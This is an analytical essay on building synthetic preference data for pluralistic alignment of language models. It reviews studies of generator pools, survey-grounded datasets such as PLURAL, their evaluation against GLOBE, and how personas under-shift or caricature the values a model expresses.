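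A pool of generators helps to the extent that its members' defaults differ. If each of four generators has a 4% chance of writing a traditional reply, the chance of getting at least one is $1-0.96^4$, or 15%. Drawing four replies from one of them gives the same chance, so adding generators with the same default only adds draws. Replacing one of the four with a generator that writes traditional replies half the time raises the chance to 56%, nearly as high as with negatively correlated sampling.

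This treats every prompt alike. Generators with the same average could still give traditional replies to different prompts, one to prompts about funerals and another to prompts about weddings. A pool of these generators would then include traditional replies to more prompts than any single generator would.

The PRISM results suggest that the 21 models differed a little. Under DPO with the smaller Llama, their replies beat independent replies from one model by 7 points for traditional values and 11 points for survival values. The two sets did equally well for secular-rational values, and PRISM's did 4 points worse for self-expression. PRISM's replies also came from older models and were much shorter, which confounds the comparison. Still, replies that one model wrote together beat those from the 21 models by a wide margin.

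Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar different models' replies are. They collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as a motto for a social media page. They then compared the replies' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. Replies from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models, where 1 means identical. DeepSeek-V3 from China and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.81. Jiang and colleagues warn that a group of models may therefore not provide true diversity. They suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from one another's output.

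Those similarities are less striking when compared with a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of about 0.1 to 0.2 for replies to unrelated requests, but only as a guide to the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed replies from 43 of the models and compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. For example, two metaphors about time might call it a river and a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models. Much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question in the same kind of prose.

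Some convergence remains after this correction. Pairs of replies in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Models also clearly give some answers more often than others, since 80% of the replies that Schaeffer and colleagues collected compared time to a river. People might do the same, but nobody has a good human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowdworkers, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

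Embeddings do not measure values. Two messages of consolation can share most of their words when one is religious and the other secular, or very few when both are secular. Artificial Hivemind makes it plausible that pooling generators adds little, but the coverage figures and the PRISM experiment are better evidence for this.

### Training on several generators' text

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, also tested training on mixed sources directly, though they too studied text rather than values. They fine-tuned two Llama models on answers to a fixed set of questions. The answers came from people, from Llama alone, or from a pool of four models. The pools of four included American and Chinese models along with French, Canadian or Emirati ones.

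They measured how predictable each tuned model's output was to the untuned Llama, using perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. A fall in perplexity suggests that the output has narrowed. For the smaller Llama and the pool of small models, perplexity was 1.30 before tuning. It fell to 1.26 after training on Llama's own answers, but rose to 1.38 after training on the four models' answers and to 2.68 after training on human answers. Using several generators thus avoided the narrowing, but it raised perplexity only about a twelfth of the way from the single-source result to the human-data result.

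The mixture also preserved more variety in vocabulary but had less effect on variety in meaning. Schaffelder and Gatt used only SFT, so their results don't show what DPO would do with the same mixture. The results support using several generators to avoid one model's style, but they give little reason to expect new values.

### Do generators from different countries have different values?

If a pool needs models with different defaults, mixing American and Chinese models is an obvious option. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two questionnaires to ten models from each country and compared their answers with those of thousands of American and Chinese people. One questionnaire covered moral concerns such as loyalty and purity. The other had 19 World Values Survey items on whether actions such as divorce can be justified.

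All the models answered more like American respondents than Chinese ones. On the World Values Survey items, their average similarity was 0.30 higher with the Americans, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones. Several models refused questions on subjects such as abortion, so the survey comparison covers 15 of the 20. On the moral questionnaire, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference to the gap. Luther and Brown found something similar with Hofstede's questionnaire, where DeepSeek's models were further from China's scores than any other models they tested.

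In *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They asked two American and two Chinese models whether they agreed with statements from an online debating site, and scored the answers on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. For instance, the American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. On all six dimensions, the two groups of models differed in the same direction as the two countries' populations.

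But for this comparison Negru and colleagues kept only the statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100. The results can therefore show the direction of the differences but almost nothing about their size. The two studies are compatible if Chinese and American models mostly agree and their few disagreements follow national lines. In that case, a developer who mixed them would gain some variety on a few topics, but far less than the companies' locations suggest. That some Indian models leaned towards American answers also suggests that a company's location is a weak guide to its model's values.

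### Whose idea of diverse values?

A generator prompted to write four replies with "diverse values" has to choose the values itself. It may produce stereotypes of people who are mostly described by others in its training data, or slight variations on the values it shows by default.

In one example that Zhang and colleagues publish, a user says "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" GPT-4o's four replies differ over whether to rest or get on with the task. This is a real but mild difference in values, and the Inglehart-Welzel dimensions don't capture it well. Qwen2.5-72B's four replies all approve of taking a break. One of Llama's replies opens with a statement that it comes from someone who values productivity, which sounds like role-play. When the researchers later built their own dataset, they told the model not to open with phrases of this kind.

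The 60% coverage figure may also include many mildly traditional replies, since the judge only had to rate a reply as more traditional than a balanced one.

Survey participants' choices are another reason for doubt. Americans chose Llama's default reply over the three curated ones 61% of the time and Indians 35%, with the other three countries in between. With no preference among the four replies, the figure would be 25%. Many people may like the default outlook, or the replies written to represent a value may have sounded less natural. Even so, Americans chose a curated reply 39% of the time, and ordinary sampling would often not have produced it.

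The best answer to the objection is to let people judge, as Zhang and colleagues did in their dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons (PRISM has 27,172) from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds are in languages other than English. For an opening message, the annotator saw one default reply and three replies that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had written together. In later turns, the model wrote all four together.

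A religious annotator who finds the religious reply patronising can choose a different one, and the data will include that choice. In 44% of the comparisons, annotators also explained their choice, so a developer may be able to tell whether someone rejected religion or a bad imitation of it. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which helps separate real disagreement from one person's whim.

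Better sampling and human judges together give a much wider choice of replies than before, but Llama still wrote every reply that the annotators could choose from. It also wrote the 1,146 English prompts that annotators started with, and was instructed to avoid politics and health. The annotators later added messages of their own. They were not a cross-section of their countries, since all of them needed some English and about four in five of the Indians and Americans had a degree.

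### When a model also chooses

The defence depends on people choosing the preferred reply, but many developers want to avoid paying people to do this. If a model supplies the label instead, nobody who holds the values checks whether the reply expresses them well.

In the PRISM experiment, GPT-4o received a definition of traditional values that mentioned religion, family ties and deference to authority, and picked the reply that fitted it best. This method is fine for testing whether models can learn a value, but if it were used to make preference data, it could reward the reply with the most piety and patriotism, whether or not any religious person would want to read it. A reply based on the generator's stereotype would then become the preferred response because it matched the judge's stereotype.

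Models are also weaker judges where people disagree. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and compared the averages with scores from language models, including models built specifically to judge. The match was clearly worse for the replies that divided people most, and pluralistic data consists largely of such cases. Some of the drop may come from the averaging rather than the models, because an average is a poor summary of a divided group.

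A model may favour its own writing as well. In Schaffelder and Gatt's tests, the smaller Llama, before any fine-tuning, scored its own summaries 0.26 higher than other models' on a scale from 0 to 1. Song describes using a judge from a different model family as a remedy. That may reduce the favouritism, but a judge from another family can have the same default values, and it has no record of what religious people prefer.

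## The view that survey answers can supply the values while the model only writes

Survey grounding starts from a position that a real person stated in an interview, and the generator only has to write a preferred response that expresses it. On this view, the generator's defaults matter less because the respondent's answer determines which response is preferred. Better sampling, by contrast, relies on the generator to produce values other than its defaults.

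A small calculation shows the appeal. Suppose a share $s$ of respondents give the secular answer to a question, and the generator gets the position the wrong way round in a share $e$ of triplets. The share of triplets that prefer the secular response is then

$$s(1-e)+(1-s)e$$

If 30% of respondents are secular and the generator makes the wrong response win 2% of the time, the secular response wins in 30.8% of pairs. Strong secular defaults in the generator don't change that share unless they cause more mistakes. If the same generator chose the labels, the share could be far higher. But this calculation covers only which response wins, and the scenario, the arguments and the losing response still come from the generator.

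### Early attempts

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) was the first attempt at this approach. The researchers used GPT-4 only to reword 50 World Values Survey questions and kept each country's average answer fixed, because letting the model write cultural content freely could introduce its own bias. They then trained versions of GPT-3.5 for nine cultures, which improved its average score by about 8% on 59 tests, most of which involved detecting offensive or hateful text.

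Even rewording can change a value. One published rewording turned the goal of making one's parents proud into a goal to "bring vanity to my parents". Fifty people rated the rewordings 4.6 out of 5 for similarity to the originals, so such slips were probably uncommon. A more serious limitation is that one average answer represented each culture, and the average of Jordan and Iraq represented all Arabs, which removed disagreement within each country before the generator wrote anything.

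Some of the same researchers then gave the generator more freedom. In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 play both sides of a conversation about a survey question. Lily, from an English-speaking culture, talked with a character from another culture, such as Abdul. The prompt included the survey answer from that character's culture. In one published example where the answer was left out, Abdul contradicted Arab respondents, who strongly agreed that children suffer when their mother works for pay. GPT-4 later extracted the characters' opinions, rewrote those that contradicted the survey and discarded any that still did.

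Agarwal and colleagues, who made PLURAL, describe CulturePark as using only the survey's questions, but CulturePark's prompts also contained the recorded answers. The survey did not supply the reasons for those answers. A respondent can only say "strongly agree" about making parents proud, and the model added that pleasing one's parents is a sign of respect and love.

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how much models learn from survey answers alone. For *From Surveys to Narratives*, they trained separate versions of a model on survey data from ten cultures and tested every version on every culture's offensive-language tasks. If training taught each version its own culture's norms, it should do best on that culture's texts. They measured this with a score called C-DIST:

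$$\text{C-DIST}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}$$

Here $M_{ji}$ is the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of the version for culture $j$ on texts from culture $i$, and $n$ is the number of cultures. The overall score is 1 if each culture's own version does best on that culture's texts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.76 after training on survey data. Adding short scenarios about social norms, such as how to treat elders at a formal gathering, raised this to 0.89. Two other models each gained only 0.02, and adding Wikipedia articles as well lowered all three models' scores to or below their survey-only levels.

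C-DIST is also flawed because a high score can mean either that the versions specialised or that they barely differ. If training had no effect, all ten versions would be identical and the score would be a perfect 1. Survey training reduced the share of invalid answers, from 21% to 11% for Llama, which is a more useful result. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that the training improved instruction-following more than cultural understanding, which makes CultureLLM's gains harder to interpret.

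*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison, also found that survey data transfers unevenly. Training Llama on Chinese survey answers lowered its average score on two Chinese tasks from 30 to 23, while training it on CultureLLM's reworded version raised the score to 32. Data that GPT-4o wrote from web searches, in the same format as the tests, raised it to 50. But the matching format was a large advantage, and one of the tasks was spam detection, which has little to do with values.

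These studies mostly asked models to classify text. A developer who wants a model to give advice needs examples of advice, and PLURAL supplies them.

### How PLURAL turns answers into triplets

Agarwal and colleagues took the joint European and World Values Survey data and put related questions back into the 59 groups in which interviewers had asked them. The psychologist Milton Rokeach distinguished prescriptive beliefs, about what people ought to do or pursue, from descriptive beliefs, such as whether elections are fair, and primitive beliefs, which concern the self and fundamental truths. Agarwal and colleagues kept only the groups about prescriptive beliefs. Two researchers labelled the groups separately and agreed on 80% of them. The team kept the 35 groups that at least one of them had labelled prescriptive and added six after a second look, for a total of 41.

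The filter makes sense for a dataset about advice, but it removes some useful answers. The examples of primitive beliefs include belief in God and how often someone attends religious services. For a triplet about grief, these answers would best indicate whether the respondent would welcome a religious reply. Without them, the generator has to infer this from other answers, such as which qualities children should learn at home.

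The researchers then sampled 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, in proportion to the national mix of sex, age and education. In simulations, samples of this size matched that mix closely. The researchers did not match the samples on values, so a view held by 5% of a country could easily have two supporters in its sample, or eight. The countries come from all eight cultural groups on the Inglehart-Welzel map, but none is Arab and Zimbabwe is the only one in sub-Saharan Africa.

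For each respondent and question group, the generator receives a demographic profile, the questions and the answers. It writes five triplets together, with instructions to vary the scenarios. The user's message must describe a specific situation instead of restating the survey question, and both responses must take a side and argue for it. Agarwal and colleagues choose the generator at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-v3.2 to reduce the influence of any one model.

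The first pass produces terse responses, so a second pass expands each into something more like a chatbot's usual answer. Its prompt contains only the user's message, the short response, and an instruction to maintain the response's position and argue for it convincingly. The model therefore writes much of the final text without the respondent's survey answers in its prompt.

Two thousand respondents, 41 groups and five triplets per group multiply to 410,000 triplets, although Agarwal and colleagues report about 500,000. All of them are in English, which removes language differences unrelated to values. But English is the language in which models' default replies lean most clearly towards secular and self-expressive values, so using only English may make the generator's task harder.

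### A Brazilian respondent and an unofficial strike

One of the published triplets comes from the answers of a Brazilian woman in her fifties, with a lower secondary education, who lives in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people. Survey respondents say whether they have joined an unofficial strike, might do so or never would. Her triplet implies that she never would.

The generator turned this into a message from a factory worker. Her coworkers are planning an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month, and she is afraid of losing her job. The preferred response advises her not to join. It warns that she could be fired, suggests reporting the danger to management or a government agency, and tells her to put her family's stability first. The dispreferred response argues that management can't fire everyone and that change rarely comes unless people take a stand.

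The preferred response takes the respondent's side, which is the main thing the method is supposed to ensure. But she gave no reason for her answer. She may fear for her job, which is the reason the generator supplied, or she may respect authority or think that strikes harm the country. A model trained on this triplet learns to associate refusing to strike with caution about money, a link that the generator added. Neither response contains anything particularly Brazilian.

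The second pass also affected the wording of the preferred response, which refers to "the position you've shared" even though the user hasn't shared one and is asking what to do. The phrase makes sense only as an echo of the instruction to maintain a given position.

### Testing the trained models against GLOBE

To find out whether a model could learn national values from these triplets, Agarwal and colleagues used DPO to train a separate version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of five countries. Each version trained on 17,000 to 19,000 triplets pooled from that country's 100 respondents, so the test concerns national averages, not individuals.

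Agarwal and colleagues compared the results with a different survey, GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness). According to GLOBE's *About the Study*, the 2004 results are based on 17,300 middle managers in 951 food, finance and telecommunications organisations. GLOBE's researchers scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions, including power distance (acceptance of authority and status privileges) and in-group collectivism (pride in and loyalty to one's family or organisation). Each society has one set of scores for how things are and another for how they should be, according to *An overview of the 2004 study*. The second set would be the natural match for prescriptive beliefs, but Agarwal and colleagues don't specify which they used.

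The test questions come from Karinshak, Hu and colleagues (2024), who wrote 90 dilemmas for *LLM-GLOBE* and had GPT-4 write another 810. One asks whether to award bonuses on merit or equally. A judge model, in this case GPT-5 Mini, scores each answer from 1 to 7 on the relevant dimension. The error for a country is the average distance between the model's mean scores and the managers' scores:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{d=1}^{9}\left|\hat\mu_d-\mu_d^*\right|$$

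Here $\hat\mu_d$ is the model's mean score on dimension $d$ over 100 dilemmas, and $\mu_d^*$ is the country's GLOBE score.

Training on PLURAL reduced the error in all five countries (Brazil, India, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe). The reductions ranged from 15.7% in Japan to 27.7% in India, where the error fell from 1.30 to 0.94 points on the seven-point scale. Telling the untrained model the user's country reduced the error by only 1.4% to 6.3%, and none of these reductions was statistically significant.

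More surprisingly, putting the country's GLOBE scores directly into the prompt often didn't help either, even though the test compared the model's answers with those same scores. The small model may have been unable to turn nine numbers into suitable advice. A larger one might manage it, so the comparison doesn't show that training is always better than prompting. The gains from training also varied by model. For Brazil, two Qwen models improved by only 6.7% and 6.0%, although the researchers did not adjust the training settings for them.

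GLOBE is a useful test because its questions and respondents differ from those behind PLURAL, so a model cannot do well just by memorising survey answers. But middle managers surveyed more than twenty years ago are an odd standard for a whole country's values today. GPT-5 Mini also wrote about a third of the training data it was helping to evaluate. This is a limited concern because the target scores came from people, and other strong models gave very similar scores when they judged 500 of the answers.

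A general shift that suits all five countries, such as one towards greater acceptance of hierarchy, could also lower the error. The trained models did end up much more alike than the countries are. Scoring the Brazilian model against India's profile, and the Indian model against Brazil's, would have helped separate a general shift from country-specific learning, but Agarwal and colleagues report no such test.

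Averaged over the countries, the models moved closer to GLOBE on seven of the nine dimensions. They moved further away on humane orientation, which covers kindness and generosity, and barely changed on gender egalitarianism. The lack of change on gender egalitarianism is a problem for the view, because models' defaults can be furthest from people's answers on gender. When Karinshak and colleagues tested four Chinese models on the dilemmas, the models averaged 6.2 for gender egalitarianism, against 3.7 for Chinese managers, which was the largest gap on any dimension.

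Agarwal and colleagues suggest that safety training makes a model resist answers that are less egalitarian. Alternatively, the generators may have softened those answers when they wrote the data. If a respondent said that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL's method requires the generators to argue for that view, and developers train models to avoid writing such arguments.

### What people in three countries thought

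To check the results without relying on a model's scores, Agarwal and colleagues recruited 176 people from Brazil, India and Japan. Each evaluator saw ten dilemmas, with two responses to each, and chose the response more typical of values in their country without knowing which model had written which.

Evaluators chose the PLURAL-trained model over the untrained one with a probability of 0.66, where 0.5 would mean no preference. The figure was 0.72 in India and 0.71 in Japan. In Brazil it was 0.58, which was not statistically significant.

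A second comparison used a model trained on Community Alignment. This comparison is more interesting because Community Alignment's values came from people's choices among finished replies instead of from survey answers. The PLURAL-trained model's overall win probability was 0.57, which was not significant. It had a clear lead in India, at 0.62, but almost none in Brazil, at 0.52. Community Alignment supplied more training examples for both countries, so PLURAL did at least as well with less data.

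These probabilities probably overstate how often a user would notice a difference. The researchers chose the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most. This favoured neither model in advance, but the two responses to an ordinary request would often be harder to tell apart. The evaluators were also mostly young men in Brazil and India, and 52 of the 68 Indians were under 30.

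The researchers asked evaluators what was typical of a country, and a clichéd response can meet that standard. One Indian evaluator praised a suggestion to keep a family in touch through a WhatsApp group as "quintessentially Indian", but this cultural detail is little evidence of whether the model had learned what Indians value. A Japanese evaluator said that Japanese society emphasises harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The researchers also asked which response fitted the evaluators' own values, but did not analyse the answers because the sample was too small to represent a population. For pluralistic alignment, people's own values matter at least as much as their idea of the national character.

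### Survey answers against invented Indians

These results don't show that the survey answers were responsible. Three strong generators may already encode enough information about India to produce useful data without them, in which case the survey would add expense without improving the data.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this with PersonaHub, which *Polypersona* (2025) describes as a collection of one billion personas that Tencent AI Lab curated from web data. They selected about 1,300 personas that mentioned India and had the same generators write triplets for them in the same two passes. They then trained one version of Llama on 5,000 of these triplets and another on 5,000 Indian triplets from PLURAL.

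| Training data | Error against GLOBE for India | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| Invented personas, 5,000 triplets | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| Survey answers, 5,000 triplets | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| Survey answers, all Indian triplets | 0.943 | −27.7% |

This is the best evidence for survey grounding. The generators, the writing process and the amount of data were the same, so none of them can explain the difference. The survey triplets came from only 100 people and the others from many more personas, so greater variety did not make up for the missing survey answers. Invented personas did about as well as the best result from naming the country in a prompt, which fits the view that a generator working from its own associations adds little.

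But the comparison does not quite isolate the effect of the answers, because PLURAL's prompts contained both questions about values and a respondent's answers, whereas the personas came with neither. The survey triplets may have worked better partly because all of them were about value conflicts. A cleaner test would give the generator the same respondents and questions but have it guess the answers. If data from guesses worked as well as data from real answers, that would suggest the advantage came from the questions rather than the respondents' answers.

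The personas may also have represented Indians poorly. The researchers selected any persona that contained the letters "india", which could include a foreign tourist visiting India or, unless they removed such cases, someone from Indiana. Carefully written Indian personas might have closed part of the gap.

The test covers only India, where PLURAL had helped most, and one model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers also give no margin of error for the comparison. A gap of 0.14 points on a seven-point scale is encouraging, but the test needs repeating in a country where the gains were smaller, such as Japan.

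### What the generator still decides

A survey answer gives a person's position on a general question, but the generator determines the situation in which that position matters. Another published triplet is based on the profile of an Indian man over 60 who has less than a primary education and lives in a city of at least 100,000 people. The generator made him a village rice farmer whose family has grown the crop for generations. The preferred response advises him to put society's need for water first, which may well be what his answers implied, but the scenario fits a stereotype of old, uneducated Indians better than it fits his profile.

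The generator also determines how strongly a triplet argues. Many survey questions let respondents choose a point near the middle of a scale, but the prompt requires the generator to take sides and avoid sounding neutral. An answer that divorce is sometimes justifiable could therefore become a triplet that firmly defends it. In this way, PLURAL can preserve the direction of people's answers but exaggerate their strength. Since most people in the five-country YouGov survey were near the balanced middle, this could make a population look more divided than it is.

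The generator also invents the dispreferred response. The survey records what someone chose from a fixed list, so no respondent ever rejected that response. Its content affects the value gap, which is how far the two responses differ in the values they express. DPO learns from the difference between the responses, so if the dispreferred one is poorly argued, the trained model could learn to prefer better arguments rather than the respondent's values. PLURAL guards against this by prompting the generator to make a strong case for both sides. In the rice farmer's triplet, though, both responses appeal to heritage and ancestors, and they differ mainly over whether honouring them means changing crops or keeping the same ones.

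The generator also supplies the cultural details. Agarwal and colleagues found some convincing ones, such as Japanese terms for filial duty and for causing others trouble, but also Western names in a Malaysian scenario and a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. A reader who knows the country can catch mistakes like these, but a plausible but wrong reason for a respondent's answer is much harder to catch because the interviewer never recorded the real one.

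## Whether personas and instructions change the values a generator expresses

Most synthetic data for pluralistic alignment depends on telling a generator whose values to adopt. If these instructions barely change the values the generator expresses, the data will mostly reflect its default values, however many personas the developer lists. If they do change those values, the developer still has to check whether the new ones resemble those of the people described in the prompt.

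A generator can misrepresent the groups it plays in two opposite ways. Suppose 60% of regular churchgoers and 30% of other people want the religious reply to a message about grief. A generator might choose that reply 22% of the time when it plays a churchgoer and 18% of the time when it plays someone else. This is called under-shifting, because the persona hardly changes the default. Another generator might choose it 95% and 5% of the time, which is called caricature because it exaggerates the difference between the groups.

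Caricature is harder to notice in a finished dataset because the errors largely cancel out in the total, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of two equal groups. But the many churchgoers who would prefer a secular reply have almost disappeared from the data.

### Personas that hardly move the answers

*Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and Cho, 2024) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on two questionnaires about morals and values. For each questionnaire, it used 200 personas built from randomly chosen attributes such as age, sex, religion, occupation and country. On average, about 60% of a model's answers fell on a single option of the six-point scale.

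To compare moral concerns, they calculated an inertia index for each one:

$$I(d)=1-\frac{H(p_d)}{\log_2 6}$$

Here $p_d$ is the distribution of answers about concern $d$ over the six options, and $H$ is its entropy, a measure of spread. The index is 0 if the answers are evenly spread and 1 if they are all the same. They also used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how much the personas changed the distribution of answers. It is 0 if the personas changed nothing.

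| Moral concern | Inertia index | Change due to personas | Answers in the top two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.29 | 91% |
| Harm | 0.46 | 0.29 | 89% |
| Loyalty | 0.20 | 0.47 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.48 | 66% |
| Purity | 0.17 | 0.43 | 62% |

Personas had the least effect on harm and fairness. A persona's religion had a large effect on tradition. In the three models examined for this, the average tradition score was 2.48 for personas with no religion and 4.32 for Orthodox ones. A persona's sex made almost no difference to any value.

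Some of the inertia that Lee and colleagues treat as a bias in the models may accurately reflect people's values. One item states that hurting a defenceless animal is among the worst things a person can do. Most people probably agree with that whatever their age or job, and the index is high both when a model fails to adapt to personas and when nearly everyone shares a value. The models are also old by now. The contrast between values has held up better, because later studies with newer models also find that religious values are easy to shift.

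*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's preferences with those of people in each of 20 countries. It uses dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people around the world made 40 million choices about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. The comparison covers six attributes, such as young over old or many over few, and the misalignment score is the distance between the model's six preferences and the people's.

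Phi-4 scored 0.454 with no information about the country. Adding a paragraph that described the country's values, drawn from the World Values Survey, barely changed the score, to 0.452. When Phi-4 answered as six sociodemographic personas and the answers were combined, the score fell to 0.364, so prompting could change the score even though the paragraph did not. The paragraph may have had little effect because facts about a country's religiosity and trust don't indicate whether its people would spare a jogger over someone unfit, and the model had to work out the connection itself.

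### A panel of personas and what it adds

Dao-Sy and colleagues' own remedy, DISCA, uses four personas for each country. Three represent young, middle-aged and older people, and the fourth represents the country as a whole. Under each persona, the model scores both options in a dilemma, and the difference between the scores shows which option it favours and how strongly. The average difference across the four personas, with some adjustments, becomes the new answer.

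The reason for adjusting is that an average means less when the personas disagree. Suppose each persona's answer equals the country's true answer plus independent noise with variance $\tau^2$. If the model needs a correction of size $\Delta$ to match the country, and there are $N$ personas, then the best fraction of the panel's correction to apply is

$$\gamma^*=\frac{\Delta^2}{\Delta^2+\tau^2/N}$$

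With four personas and a needed correction $\Delta$ of 1, the best fraction is 0.8 if the variance is 1 and 0.5 if the variance is 4. Nobody knows $\Delta$ in advance, so DISCA follows the principle loosely. It searches near the average for an answer that no persona strongly opposes, runs the search twice, and keeps less of the result if the two runs differ. It then pulls each answer towards a running average of its earlier answers for the same country.

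DISCA lowered misalignment in all seven open-weight models tested, by 10% to 24% in six of them and by 3% in the smallest. Phi-4's score fell to 0.346.

Tests that removed or replaced parts of DISCA undercut much of its rationale. Most of the gain came from the panel and the running average. Removing the search near the average slightly improved results for all seven models. On two Qwen models, averaging the personas and adding the same running average did slightly better than full DISCA.

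Giving those Qwen models the profile of a random country, or of the most distant one, raised misalignment by at most about 0.02. Much of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on which country the panel represents. Averaging makes a model's choices less extreme, which lowers the misalignment score for any country. By the last of a country's 310 dilemmas, the running average has 93% of the weight, so the answer hardly depends on the dilemma itself. That may be acceptable for estimating a national average, but it would be useless for writing triplets.

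A developer could still use the panel of personas to choose among generated passages. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B wrote five short passages for each of 288 prompts that didn't name a country, and the personas' scores determined which passage to keep. The test counted cultural details typical of the target country, not values, and the count in the chosen passages rose from 8 to 47 with DISCA and to 49 with a plain average of the personas' scores.

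### Personas that turn into caricatures

Dao-Sy and colleagues used a panel partly because a single persona can move a model too far. Their evidence comes from Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*. Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 10,000 crash dilemmas and 14 personas in seven opposing pairs, such as old and young or conservative and progressive. They then measured how far apart each pair was:

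$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9}\bigl(a_i^{(1)}-a_i^{(2)}\bigr)^2}$$

Here $a_i^{(1)}$ and $a_i^{(2)}$ are the two personas' preferences on attribute $i$, such as sparing people of higher social status, on a scale from −1 to 1. The researchers calculated the same distance for the corresponding groups of real participants.

Among people, the largest distances were between age groups and between men and women, and political views made little difference. In GPT-4o, politics made the most difference, with a distance of 0.48. The conservative persona favoured people of higher status, and the progressive persona favoured people of lower status, which reversed the model's default. No group of real participants reversed the general human preference on any of the nine attributes.

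A prompt that states only "You are a progressive person" is likely to produce a caricature, since it describes nothing about the person except their politics. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) found caricature even with more detailed profiles that listed age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. They compared three current models, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with respondents to American surveys on subjects such as climate policy, taxes and veterans' care.

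| Measure | Simulated people relative to real ones |
|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.6 to 4.6 times |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4 to 2.2 times |
| Share of variation in answers that party explains | 2.5 to 7.6 times |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.4 to 0.9 times |

Most real people form opinions issue by issue, and mainly those who follow politics closely hold their party's full set of views. Almost everyone in the simulated public held the full set. A dataset built from such personas would contain plenty of disagreement between the parties but few religious Democrats who oppose abortion or Republicans who favour climate regulation.

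GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every measure, but this doesn't necessarily mean that stronger models caricature more. It answered all of a persona's questions in one output, while the other two models answered them separately, and having its earlier answers in context may have made it more consistent. Developers who have a generator write several triplets for one person in a single output, as PLURAL does, could face the same problem.

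Bang and colleagues also tried the usual remedies, such as a higher temperature, a longer backstory or a reminder that real people hold mixed views. These weakened the correlations, but mostly by making the answers random. With Qwen, a persona's two sets of answers agreed with each other only 33% to 59% as well as real people's answers given ten days apart. In preference data, this would produce a persona that defends tradition in one triplet and rejects it in the next for no reason.

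Their alternative gives each persona lasting differences from its party. The prompt states how closely the person follows politics, how important six broad values are to them, and the issues on which they are more liberal or conservative than people with similar politics. Personas that follow politics less differ on more issues. When the researchers compared methods at the same level of consistency, this one came closest to the human correlations in all six combinations of open model and survey, though not as close as a second sample of real people would have.

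Because the departures are random draws, the method can restore roughly the right amount of disagreement within a party, but it can't show who disagrees about what. Real respondents' survey answers show both. The comparison with PersonaHub's invented Indians did not measure this advantage of survey grounding because it concerned a national average.

### What the generator adds to a persona

A developer who wants richer personas often has a model write them. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects the values of a simulated population. The study sampled 1,000 people for each US state from census data and had six open models add detail to them in different ways, producing about a million personas.

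| Persona type | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nothing, since age, sex, race and state come from the census |
| Objective tabular | Income, education, occupation and similar facts, chosen from fixed categories |
| Subjective tabular | The same facts, plus open-ended traits such as political affiliation and leisure interests |
| Descriptive | A free-form description of the person, starting from the census facts |

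The researchers then asked models how each persona would vote. With Llama 3.1 70B writing the personas and casting the votes, the meta personas came closest to the real result of the 2024 presidential election. The simulated electorate moved left as the share of model-written detail grew, and with descriptive personas, every state voted Democratic. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed the same drift, even though the models had probably seen those results in training.

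Questions outside politics showed a similar pattern. Personas with more model-written detail were more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheap one, a liberal arts degree over a science degree, and *La La Land* over *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could not tell which version of the personas was more accurate.

The descriptive personas contained many words such as "love", "proud" and "community" and very little about hardship. It is plausible that the models described pleasant, public-spirited people and then associated such people with progressive opinions, but word counts can't establish this.

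The drift can also run to the right: Yi-34B, a Chinese model, leaned strongly that way when it simulated the 2020 election. The more general danger is that the generator can add its own associations wherever the developer leaves a detail open. Even when the developer fixes the categories, the model still determines the proportions within them, such as how many personas have degrees.

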